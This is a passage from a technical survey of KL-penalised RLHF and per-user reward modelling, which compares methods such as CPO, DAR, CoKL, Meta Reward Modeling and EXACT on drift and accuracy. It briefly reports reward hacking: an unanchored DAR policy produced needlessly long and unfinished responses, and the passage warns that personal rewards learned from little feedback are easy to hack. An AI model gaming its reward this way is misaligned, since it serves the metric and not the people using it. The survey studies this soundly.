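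CPO's advantage was smaller when the undamaged model was the base policy. Its length-corrected win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%, each with a margin of error of about two points. With a newer judge, CPO scored 34.0%, compared with 23.9% for a clipped version of DPO that closely resembles the bare HyPO rule. Yang and colleagues didn't measure drift, but accuracy on a test of following precise instructions rose from 32.4% before tuning to 34.0% with DPO and 35.1% with CPO.

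### Several base models at once

A developer who distrusts one base model's habits could anchor the policy to several models. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, study the objective

R(π) − β[α₁ KL(π‖p₁) + α₂ KL(π‖p₂) + …]

where the weights αᵢ add up to one. Earlier work had optimised an approximation to this objective, and they give the exact solution:

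π(y) ∝ p₁(y)^α₁ · p₂(y)^α₂ · … · exp(r(y)/β)

The policy is a weighted geometric mean of the base models, tilted by the reward. This follows from expanding the logarithms in the penalty, which shows that the weighted sum of KL divergences equals the KL divergence from the rescaled geometric mean, plus a constant that doesn't depend on π.

Suppose we add a second base model that gives A and B equally often, and weight the two models equally. Their geometric mean reduces the odds against B from 9:1 to 3:1. At β = 1, the user who likes B then gets it 48% of the time, the same as with tempering that halves the exponent on the original base model. If the second model instead favoured B by 9:1, the two biases would cancel and this user would get B 73% of the time.

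Models with opposite habits are therefore useful, but a geometric mean excludes any response that has zero probability under even one base model. The combined policy also gives that response zero probability, however likely it is under the other models and however much the user favours it. Very low probabilities have nearly the same effect. If B has a probability of one in a million under the first model and one half under the second, the equal-weight geometric mean gives it a probability of 0.1%.

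Reversing the KL divergences avoids the veto. With the penalty KL(pᵢ‖π), the anchor becomes the ordinary weighted average of the base models, which gives B 25% in the same example. The reversed penalty therefore better suits a user whose preferred style exists in only one of the models. But the average also keeps every response that any of the models produces, including those the user dislikes.

Aminian and colleagues prove that the loss from estimating the reward with n comparisons shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the loss includes the original penalty, and to 1/√n if it counts only true reward. The constants in these bounds are very large. If rewards range from 0 to 3, one factor in the first bound is about 190 million, so the guarantee means little for a person who has supplied a few hundred comparisons.

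The paper is purely theoretical and includes no measurements of helpfulness or retained ability. Drift is also harder to interpret with several anchors. For example, if one model favours A over B by 9:1 and another favours B over A by 9:1, their geometric mean is an even split, which is 0.51 nats from each model before the reward has any effect.

### Anchoring to the initial and current models

Besides the KL penalty, reinforcement learning usually has a second restraint, which prevents any one update from moving the policy too far from the current model. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two increasingly conflict as training proceeds, because the policy has to stay in the region that both allow. They combine them into one penalty:

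β[α KL(π‖p) + (1 − α) KL(π‖πₜ)]

Here p is the initial model and πₜ is the model after t updates. This is the objective with several base models again, except that one of the anchors moves. Each update aims for

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ p(y)^α · πₜ(y)^(1−α) · exp(r(y)/β)

He and colleagues say that the moving anchor gives the policy access to high-reward responses beyond the initial model's reach. The formula suggests a less dramatic explanation. The first update is an ordinary tilt with strength 1/β. If πₜ is a tilt of p with strength sₜ, then πₜ₊₁ is also a tilt of p, with strength

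sₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)sₜ + 1/β

The strength settles at 1/(αβ). With exact updates, the method therefore follows the same curve of tilts as ordinary KL tuning and ends at the policy that a penalty of αβ would give. For the user who likes B, with β = 1 and α = 0.1, the chance of B is 23% after one update, 43% after two and 63% after three, and it eventually exceeds 99.9%. Any improvement over a well-chosen ordinary penalty must come from how well the algorithm approximates these policies.

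That can still be valuable, since real training often falls short of the tilt. When He and colleagues added the double penalty to PPO on a helpfulness task, its win rate against the initial model rose from 81% to between 88% and 90%. Their own method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), samples responses from the current model and trains the model to imitate them, with the weight

[p(y)/πₜ(y)]^α · exp(A(y)/β)

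where A(y) is the response's reward minus the average for its prompt. A cap on the weight stops a few responses from dominating.

With Qwen2-7B, DAR's responses won 92.4% of comparisons with the initial model's, averaged over three tasks, while GRPO's won 85.2%. Most of the difference came from summarisation, where DAR won 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. They were almost equal on harmlessness. Gains were smaller when the starting model had already learned to follow instructions and the reward came from human preference data. In that setting, DAR beat the initial model 54.2% of the time after correction for length, compared with 52.3% for the next best method.

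He et al. report that DAR gets more reward at the same KL than the methods they compared it with, but they measure DAR's KL with the two-anchor penalty. At α = 0.1, a policy 10 nats from the initial model and 0.1 nats from the current one would have a penalty of only 1.09 (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1). The comparison therefore doesn't establish that DAR stays closer to the initial model. They also didn't test whether models trained with DAR keep their other skills.

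Lowering α raised the reward and made responses longer. With α = 0, nothing held the policy near the initial model, and it began to hack the reward. Its responses were needlessly long, and 8% of them did not end properly. Even a small pull toward the initial model seems useful.

### The gap in correctness

A full KL penalty has a visible cost on tasks with checkable answers. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the base model is correct with probability q. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the best policy's probability of being correct, Z:

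log[Z/(1 − Z)] = log[q/(1 − q)] + 1/β

This is the tilt for a reward with two levels. Unless the base model is already perfect, Z is below 1 for every positive β. The paper also derives Z for the reversed penalty, KL(p‖π). Some values show how large the gap is:

| Base model correct | β | Correct under KL(π‖p) | Correct under KL(p‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% |
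| 0.01% | 1 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 69% | 90% |

The top row shows the user who likes B in another setting, with the neutral answer in place of the correct one. At β = 0.1, the usual penalty leaves almost no gap for questions the base model answers correctly 10% of the time, but a large gap for questions it almost never gets right.

The proposed remedy, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), penalizes only differences in how the base and tuned models divide their probability among correct answers. It ignores how often each model is correct and which mistakes it makes. The optimal policy is always correct and keeps the base model's relative preferences among correct answers. In theory, ordinary KL tuning approaches the same policy as β goes to zero. But a penalty that small has almost no effect during training, while CoKL continues to protect the variety of correct answers.

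The researchers trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, computing the penalty on a separate set of prompts with checked answers. The table shows their results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A mathematics score of 100 means the model kept all the ability it had before the chat stage, and 0 means it lost as much as a model trained without the penalty. A chat score of 100 means it gained as much as a model trained without the penalty, according to a general reward model.

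| Penalty during chat training | Mathematics retained | Chat gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Full KL(π‖p) | 26 | 102 |
| Full KL(p‖π) | 73 | 98 |
| CoKL | 75 | 101 |

Most of the improvement in retention comes from reversing the order of the KL divergence, and conditioning on correctness adds only a little. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, CoKL's main advantage over the full reversed penalty was in chat, where it scored 101 compared with 93. At 4 billion parameters, CoKL prevented only 46% of the loss in mathematics performance seen without a penalty, about the same as the full reversed penalty. The usual penalty did worse than no penalty in that case, possibly because of a problem with how the penalty was estimated.

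Chat responses have no reference answers, so using CoKL for a person's tastes would require a rule about which responses count as correct. The paper suggests applying a threshold to a continuous score, which could be the user's utility. At the optimum, the probability of each accepted response would be multiplied by 1/q, where q is the base model's chance of producing an accepted response. A bad response that the scoring wrongly accepts would become ten times as likely if q is 10%, and 10,000 times as likely if q is 0.01%. Scoring errors are therefore most dangerous for users whose preferred responses are rarest under the base model.

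## Learning a reward model for each user

Reward shaping and new anchors both start from a given reward, so to use either for one person, a developer first needs a reward model for that person. The person may supply only ten or fifty comparisons, and a network fitted to so little data would mostly memorise it. Most methods therefore learn from many users together and fit only a few numbers for each individual.

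### A user as a set of weights

A common approach writes a user's reward as a weighted sum of K base rewards:

r(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + w_K φ_K(y)

All users share the base rewards φ, which are learned functions of the prompt and response, and each user has their own weights w. One base reward might measure brevity and another warmth, though learned base rewards may not have such clear meanings. Once the base rewards are known, fitting a user's weights is ordinary logistic regression on that user's comparisons.

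The ratios between the weights determine how the user ranks responses. Their overall size scales the reward, so even with the same β, the models for two users with the same ranking can drift different amounts from the reference model.

LoRe and PReF, both from 2025, use this form. The earlier method PAL instead treats each person as a mixture of a few typical users. VPL, also earlier, uses a network to turn a person's comparisons into a hidden vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. GPO, another earlier method, uses the comparisons as context to predict the person's next comparison. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used several of these methods to pick the best of 64 responses. VPL performed best, but a ranking model that needed no labelled comparisons from the user did about as well.

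Results also depend heavily on the test. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that two recent methods, built on small language models, scored 50% to 53% on two of three benchmarks, where guessing gives 50%. One of those benchmarks, PersonalLLM, simulates users as different mixtures of existing reward models. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) simulated five users in the same way but only compared their highest-ranked responses with their lowest-ranked ones. On that test, a single reward model averaged 92%, and two of the more complex models got worse after adapting to 50 examples from each user.

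### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, look for starting weights from which a small amount of feedback is enough. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, repeats these steps during training:

1. Take a training user and split their comparisons into a support set (10%) and a query set (90%).
2. Copy the shared starting weights w₀ and improve them with one gradient step on the support set.
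3. Test the adapted weights on the query set, then change w₀ and the base rewards so that the adapted weights would have done better.

This favours a w₀ that adapts well over one that fits the average user well. For a new user, the system runs only the adaptation step and keeps the base rewards fixed.

In the third step, Cai and colleagues multiply each user's query loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ) to give more weight to users whose preferences are hard to learn. They set the threshold τ so that half the users in each batch have losses above it, and they set γ to 0.5. The extra weight is mild. For example, with a threshold of 0.7, users with losses of 0.8 and 0.6 get multipliers of 0.55 and 0.45. Emphasizing the hardest users more strongly made the results worse.

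They tested the method on PRISM, which records people's choices between chatbot replies, and on a set of Reddit summaries. The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of users who were not in the training data. On Reddit, each new user supplied 50 comparisons, and the column headings give the number each training user supplied.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 | Reddit, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
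| One shared Bradley–Terry model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Same, with newer features | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

Cai and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 1.5% over the best earlier method, but that figure is from the last row, which uses features from a newer reward model. With the older features, their method beats the best rival by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. On PRISM, most personalised methods did no better than a single model for all users.

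Accuracy rose steadily for every method tested as the number of examples from each new user increased. Meta Reward Modeling had its clearest lead with very few examples, while LoRe improved noticeably only with more examples. Fifty extra comparisons from each training user added at most half a point to Meta Reward Modeling's accuracy.

Two base rewards worked slightly better than one, and adding more made little difference. With only two, a single ratio determines a user's whole ranking, so the model can distinguish people along only one dimension of taste. Perhaps the people in these datasets differ little, or perhaps a few dozen comparisons can't reveal more. The adaptation may also be very slight. Cai and colleagues take one step with the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, here 0.001 or 0.005. Unless the base rewards take large values, that barely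 changes the reward. (The steady gains from extra examples suggest that adaptation did more than this in at least some tests.)

On PRISM, training each user's weights separately instead of from a shared starting point lowered accuracy on new users from 64.9% to 63.1%. Removing the extra emphasis on hard users lowered it from 64.9% to 64.5%, and from 37.9% to 37.2% for the worst-served tenth of new users.

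Those last figures may mostly reflect chance. PRISM users supply about 20 comparisons each, and half are used for testing. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37% by chance.

### When one user's data helps another

The base rewards must also be learned from users' comparisons. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* studies what kind of user population makes this possible. It assumes that every user's reward is a weighted sum of shared base rewards, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two responses, and that every user's policy is a tilt with the same reward strength.

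The main results need two further assumptions. First, the possible base rewards and weights must form a closed and bounded set, with rewards that vary continuously. Second, on every prompt, each user's favourite response must beat every other response by at least some fixed amount. The second assumption is demanding for free text, where a paraphrase can be almost as good as the original. The paper defends it by treating imperceptible differences in quality as no difference.

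To see why diversity matters, suppose a developer has everyone's weights right but has the base rewards wrong by a vector g(y). A user with weights w then gets a reward that is wrong by w·g(y). The average squared error across users is

gᵀGg, where G is the average of wwᵀ over users

If no user's weights have a component along g, this quantity is zero and no comparison can reveal the mistake. The diversity condition requires the quantity, averaged over the base policy's responses, to stay above some positive level for every mistake that would change which response the model ranks first. The condition holds if the users' weights together cover every direction.

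The theorem bounds regret, the utility a user loses when the model's top-ranked response isn't their true favourite. If the diversity condition holds, a learner that refits the rewards after each choice and samples from the resulting tilts keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. This is because the user's favourite response beats the second-best by some gap, so the model ranks it first once the reward estimates are close enough. If the condition fails, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret down to ε grows only as log(1/ε).

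The theorem's claim that diversity is necessary appears to add nothing, because the other assumptions already guarantee diversity. Diversity would fail only if some pairs of rewards were arbitrarily close on every response the base policy can produce, yet ranked different responses first. This can't happen, because two rewards that differ by less than half the minimum gap must rank the same response first. The paper's theorem for fixed datasets makes no separate assumption about diversity.

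The theorem covers only a fixed set of people, so diversity among training users still matters for new users. If no training user cares about political slant, the developer can't learn a base reward for it. This doesn't hurt the training users, but a new user who cares about slant has no suitable weight to adjust.

The upper bound on regret can also be very large. It grows with exp(4BM/β), where rewards lie between −B and B and users choose among M responses at a time. With B = 3, β = 1 and M = 2, that factor is about 26 billion. The paper's simulation did much better than this, but each of its ten users still supplied 40,000 choices. Even zero regret doesn't guarantee that users usually get the response they like. A model that ranks response B first for the user who likes it has no regret, although the tilt at β = 1 gives that user response B only 23% of the time.

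### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The choice of questions matters when people will answer only a few. Zhang, Huang and colleagues avoid questions that a user's earlier answers already settle (*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, 2026). They score responses automatically on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning, and track every weighting of the five scores that fits the user's choices so far.

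Suppose a user has given up one point of clarity to gain two of correctness, and on another occasion one point of correctness to gain three of clarity. For this user, a point of correctness is worth between half a point and three points of clarity. We don't need to ask whether they would give up one point of clarity for three of correctness, because the range implies that they would. We don't yet know whether they would trade the two one for one.

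For each prompt, the system samples eight responses and discards any that another response beats under every remaining weighting. It then asks about the remaining pair on which the weightings disagree most, and updates the policy with DPO. It ignores an answer that contradicts every remaining weighting by more than a set margin, since the answer may be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that out of T questions, all but roughly (log T)² compare two responses that are both still in contention. The bound requires clear gaps between good and bad responses, and it limits wasted questions, not the user's loss of utility.

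With the same number of questions, this method gave Qwen2.5-7B a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 60.7%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary online DPO. It also led on two other 7-billion-parameter models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned trade-offs with a fixed rule that one response beats another only if it is at least as good on every score, the win rate fell to 59.2%, so most of the gain seems to come from learning the trade-offs.

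The "user" in these experiments was a language model, Kimi-K3. In a separate test of personalisation, three other models each supplied the feedback and then judged the result. The method beat its best rival on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.1 to 1.3 points. These judges all applied general standards, so it is unclear how the method would do with people who want very different things.

### From a personal reward to a response

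A developer can train a separate policy for each person. *PERSA* (2026) does this for one professor's style of feedback, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward a frozen reference model. It updates only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that such adapters make it practical to store and switch between settings for millions of users. Training one policy for everyone and putting each user's history in the prompt takes fewer resources. *P-GenRM* (2026) does this with a policy trained on personalised rewards.

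*PAD* (2024), an early decoding-time method, adjusts token probabilities with a reward model that takes the user's preferences as an input. Weighted sums of base rewards suit best-of-n because the system can score each candidate once on every base reward, and choosing for a particular user then takes a few multiplications.

However, a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce better text. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) compared the accuracy of personalised reward models with that of the policies they steered during decoding, and found a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31. Reward models 20 points apart in accuracy gave almost identical policies. With a 7-billion-parameter model, putting relevant examples of the user's preferences in the prompt beat the best personalised reward model by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap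 with a reference text.

Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, also personalise through the prompt, but with a few descriptive words in place of raw examples. They start from a list of 42 attributes, such as "concise", "formal" and "empathetic". For each of a user's past comparisons, the system searches for the set of attributes A that maximises

log π(winner | x, A) − log π(loser | x, A)

where x is the prompt. It adds attributes one at a time, each time taking the one that helps most, and stops at three. When a new prompt arrives, the system finds the most similar past prompt and appends that prompt's three attributes to the new one. The same person can therefore get numbered steps for a recipe and flowing prose for study advice.

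On PRISM, EXACT predicted users' choices 66% to 67% of the time across three base models, compared with 55% to 59% when the user's history was put in the prompt. A separate reward adapter for each user scored between 50% and 59% and never did better than putting the history in the prompt. These results may overstate EXACT's accuracy, because PRISM sometimes repeats a prompt with different responses and Yu and colleagues split the comparisons at random. The most similar past prompt could therefore be the test prompt itself. On Reddit summaries, EXACT scored between 60% and 66% and did best on two of the three models.

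Yu and colleagues also generated summaries for ten users. They gave Gemini-3-Flash each user's past choices and had it compare these summaries with the base model's. EXACT won 72% to 78% of the time, and the per-user reward adapters won 64% to 71%. Each figure is based on about 150 prompts, so the standard error is around four points. Finding and adding the attributes took about 5% of total response time.

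Yu and colleagues derive their search from the KL-penalised objective, but β cancels out. The drift depends on how the model responds to three extra words, and a developer can't adjust it directly. It would be easy to measure by comparing the probability of each generated response with and without the attributes.

### Testing personal reward models

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular person wants. It takes 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society from an existing dataset, which also lists the points each asker wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash writes one answer that covers those points and one that avoids them.

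Human annotators rated the two kinds of answer on a scale of 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the user's points, and the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5. The preferred answers also scored higher on helpfulness, at 4.9 to 5.0 compared with 4.3 to 4.6, so the ratings don't quite support Ma and colleagues' description of the two as equally good in general quality.

Gemini-3-Flash was also the most accurate judge, scoring 75.9% in its best subject area. Given the user's list of points, it scored 98% to 99%. Most models had no information about the user in the main test, so 76% reflects how accurately general standards predict a user's preferences when tastes partly overlap. Adding the user's history to the input made general reward models worse. Training a separate model to guess the user's points from the history usually recovered the loss and often improved on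 the original score.

Reward models built for personalisation did no better. On an 8-billion-parameter base, PAL scored about 50% and VPL between 58% and 67%. But most of these methods were designed to use a person's past comparisons. Each user appears with only one question, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt the methods to work without those comparisons.

Ma and colleagues then tested whether a high score on their benchmark predicts a better policy. They used six general reward models to guide a small language model, first by choosing the best of 16 responses and then through reinforcement learning, and had a judge check the results against each user's points. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two older personalised benchmarks, it was at most 0.14. With only six reward models, a correlation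 has to reach about 0.83 before chance is unlikely to explain it. The least accurate of the six produced the second-best policy in both tests.

### What the studies show about drift

None of these studies includes a measured KL among its main results. Cai and colleagues did not train a policy, and they warn that personal rewards learned from little feedback may be especially easy to hack. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* and Zhang and colleagues use the same reward strength or β for all users.

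There is also little evidence about general quality. Zhang and colleagues' win rates measure it, but the judge for EXACT considered only the fit to a user's history, and the judge for Personalized RewardBench considered only the user's points. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models with user profiles in the prompt and found that irrelevant profiles lowered accuracy on factual and reasoning questions, so personalisation can lower general quality even without training.

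Ma and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in their reinforcement learning runs, so their results show what can happen without a penalty. When the six reward models were used to choose the best of 16 responses, which allows at most about 1.8 nats of drift, all six improved on the base model's average score of 0.14, reaching 0.18 to 0.23. With unpenalised training, the best policy reached 0.33, but two policies scored below the base model on average, and one of those two scored less than 0.01 in two of the three subject areas.

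### How much drift each user should get

Anyone whose preferred responses are rare under the base model needs more drift, like the user who likes B. Suppose a user values one kind of response one unit above everything else. The table shows what it takes to give them that kind 90% of the time, and what they get if everyone has a reward strength of 4.4.

| Base model's chance | Strength for 90% | Drift for 90% (nats) | Chance at strength 4.4 | Drift at strength 4.4 (nats) |
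|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.37 | 99% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 1.76 |
| 1% | 6.8 | 3.82 | 45% | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 9.1 | 5.89 | 7.5% | 0.25 |

Each time the preferred kind becomes ten times rarer, reaching 90% takes about two more nats of drift. A common β doesn't provide this extra drift. It gives the highest average utility for a given average drift, for the same reason that it does across prompts, but it does so by allowing little drift for the users who need the most. Giving these users a smaller β serves them better but lowers average utility for the same average drift.

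That assumes accurate rewards. Suppose instead that, across the base model's responses, a user's true utility and the learned reward are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and that utility has standard deviation σ. A tilt that drifts K nats then raises expected utility by ρσ√(2K). If each nat also costs c units of general quality, the best allowance is

K = ρ²σ² / 2c²

Halving the correlation cuts the best allowance to a quarter.

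As with pooled rewards, errors do more harm when they are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the loss from best-of-n can grow at least as fast as the reward model's error times √n, even when the model rates the chosen response above a newly sampled one n/(n + 1) of the time. At that rate, going from 4 candidates to 64 would multiply the loss by four. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), one version of the personal reward model, which scored each response using only the representation of its last token, chose worse responses as the number of candidates grew.

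The users who need the most drift are also likely to have the noisiest rewards, because the base model rarely produces the kind of response they prefer. If a developer samples pairs from the base model and that kind has a probability of 10%, it appears with a different kind in 18% of pairs, so about nine of 50 comparisons help reveal the user's preference. At a probability of 1%, only about one does. Zhang and colleagues choose the most useful pair from eight sampled responses, but this helps only if the rare kind is among the eight, which happens 8% of the time when its probability is 1%. A developer could instead prompt the model for unusual styles, perhaps with attributes like EXACT's, and ask the user to compare those.
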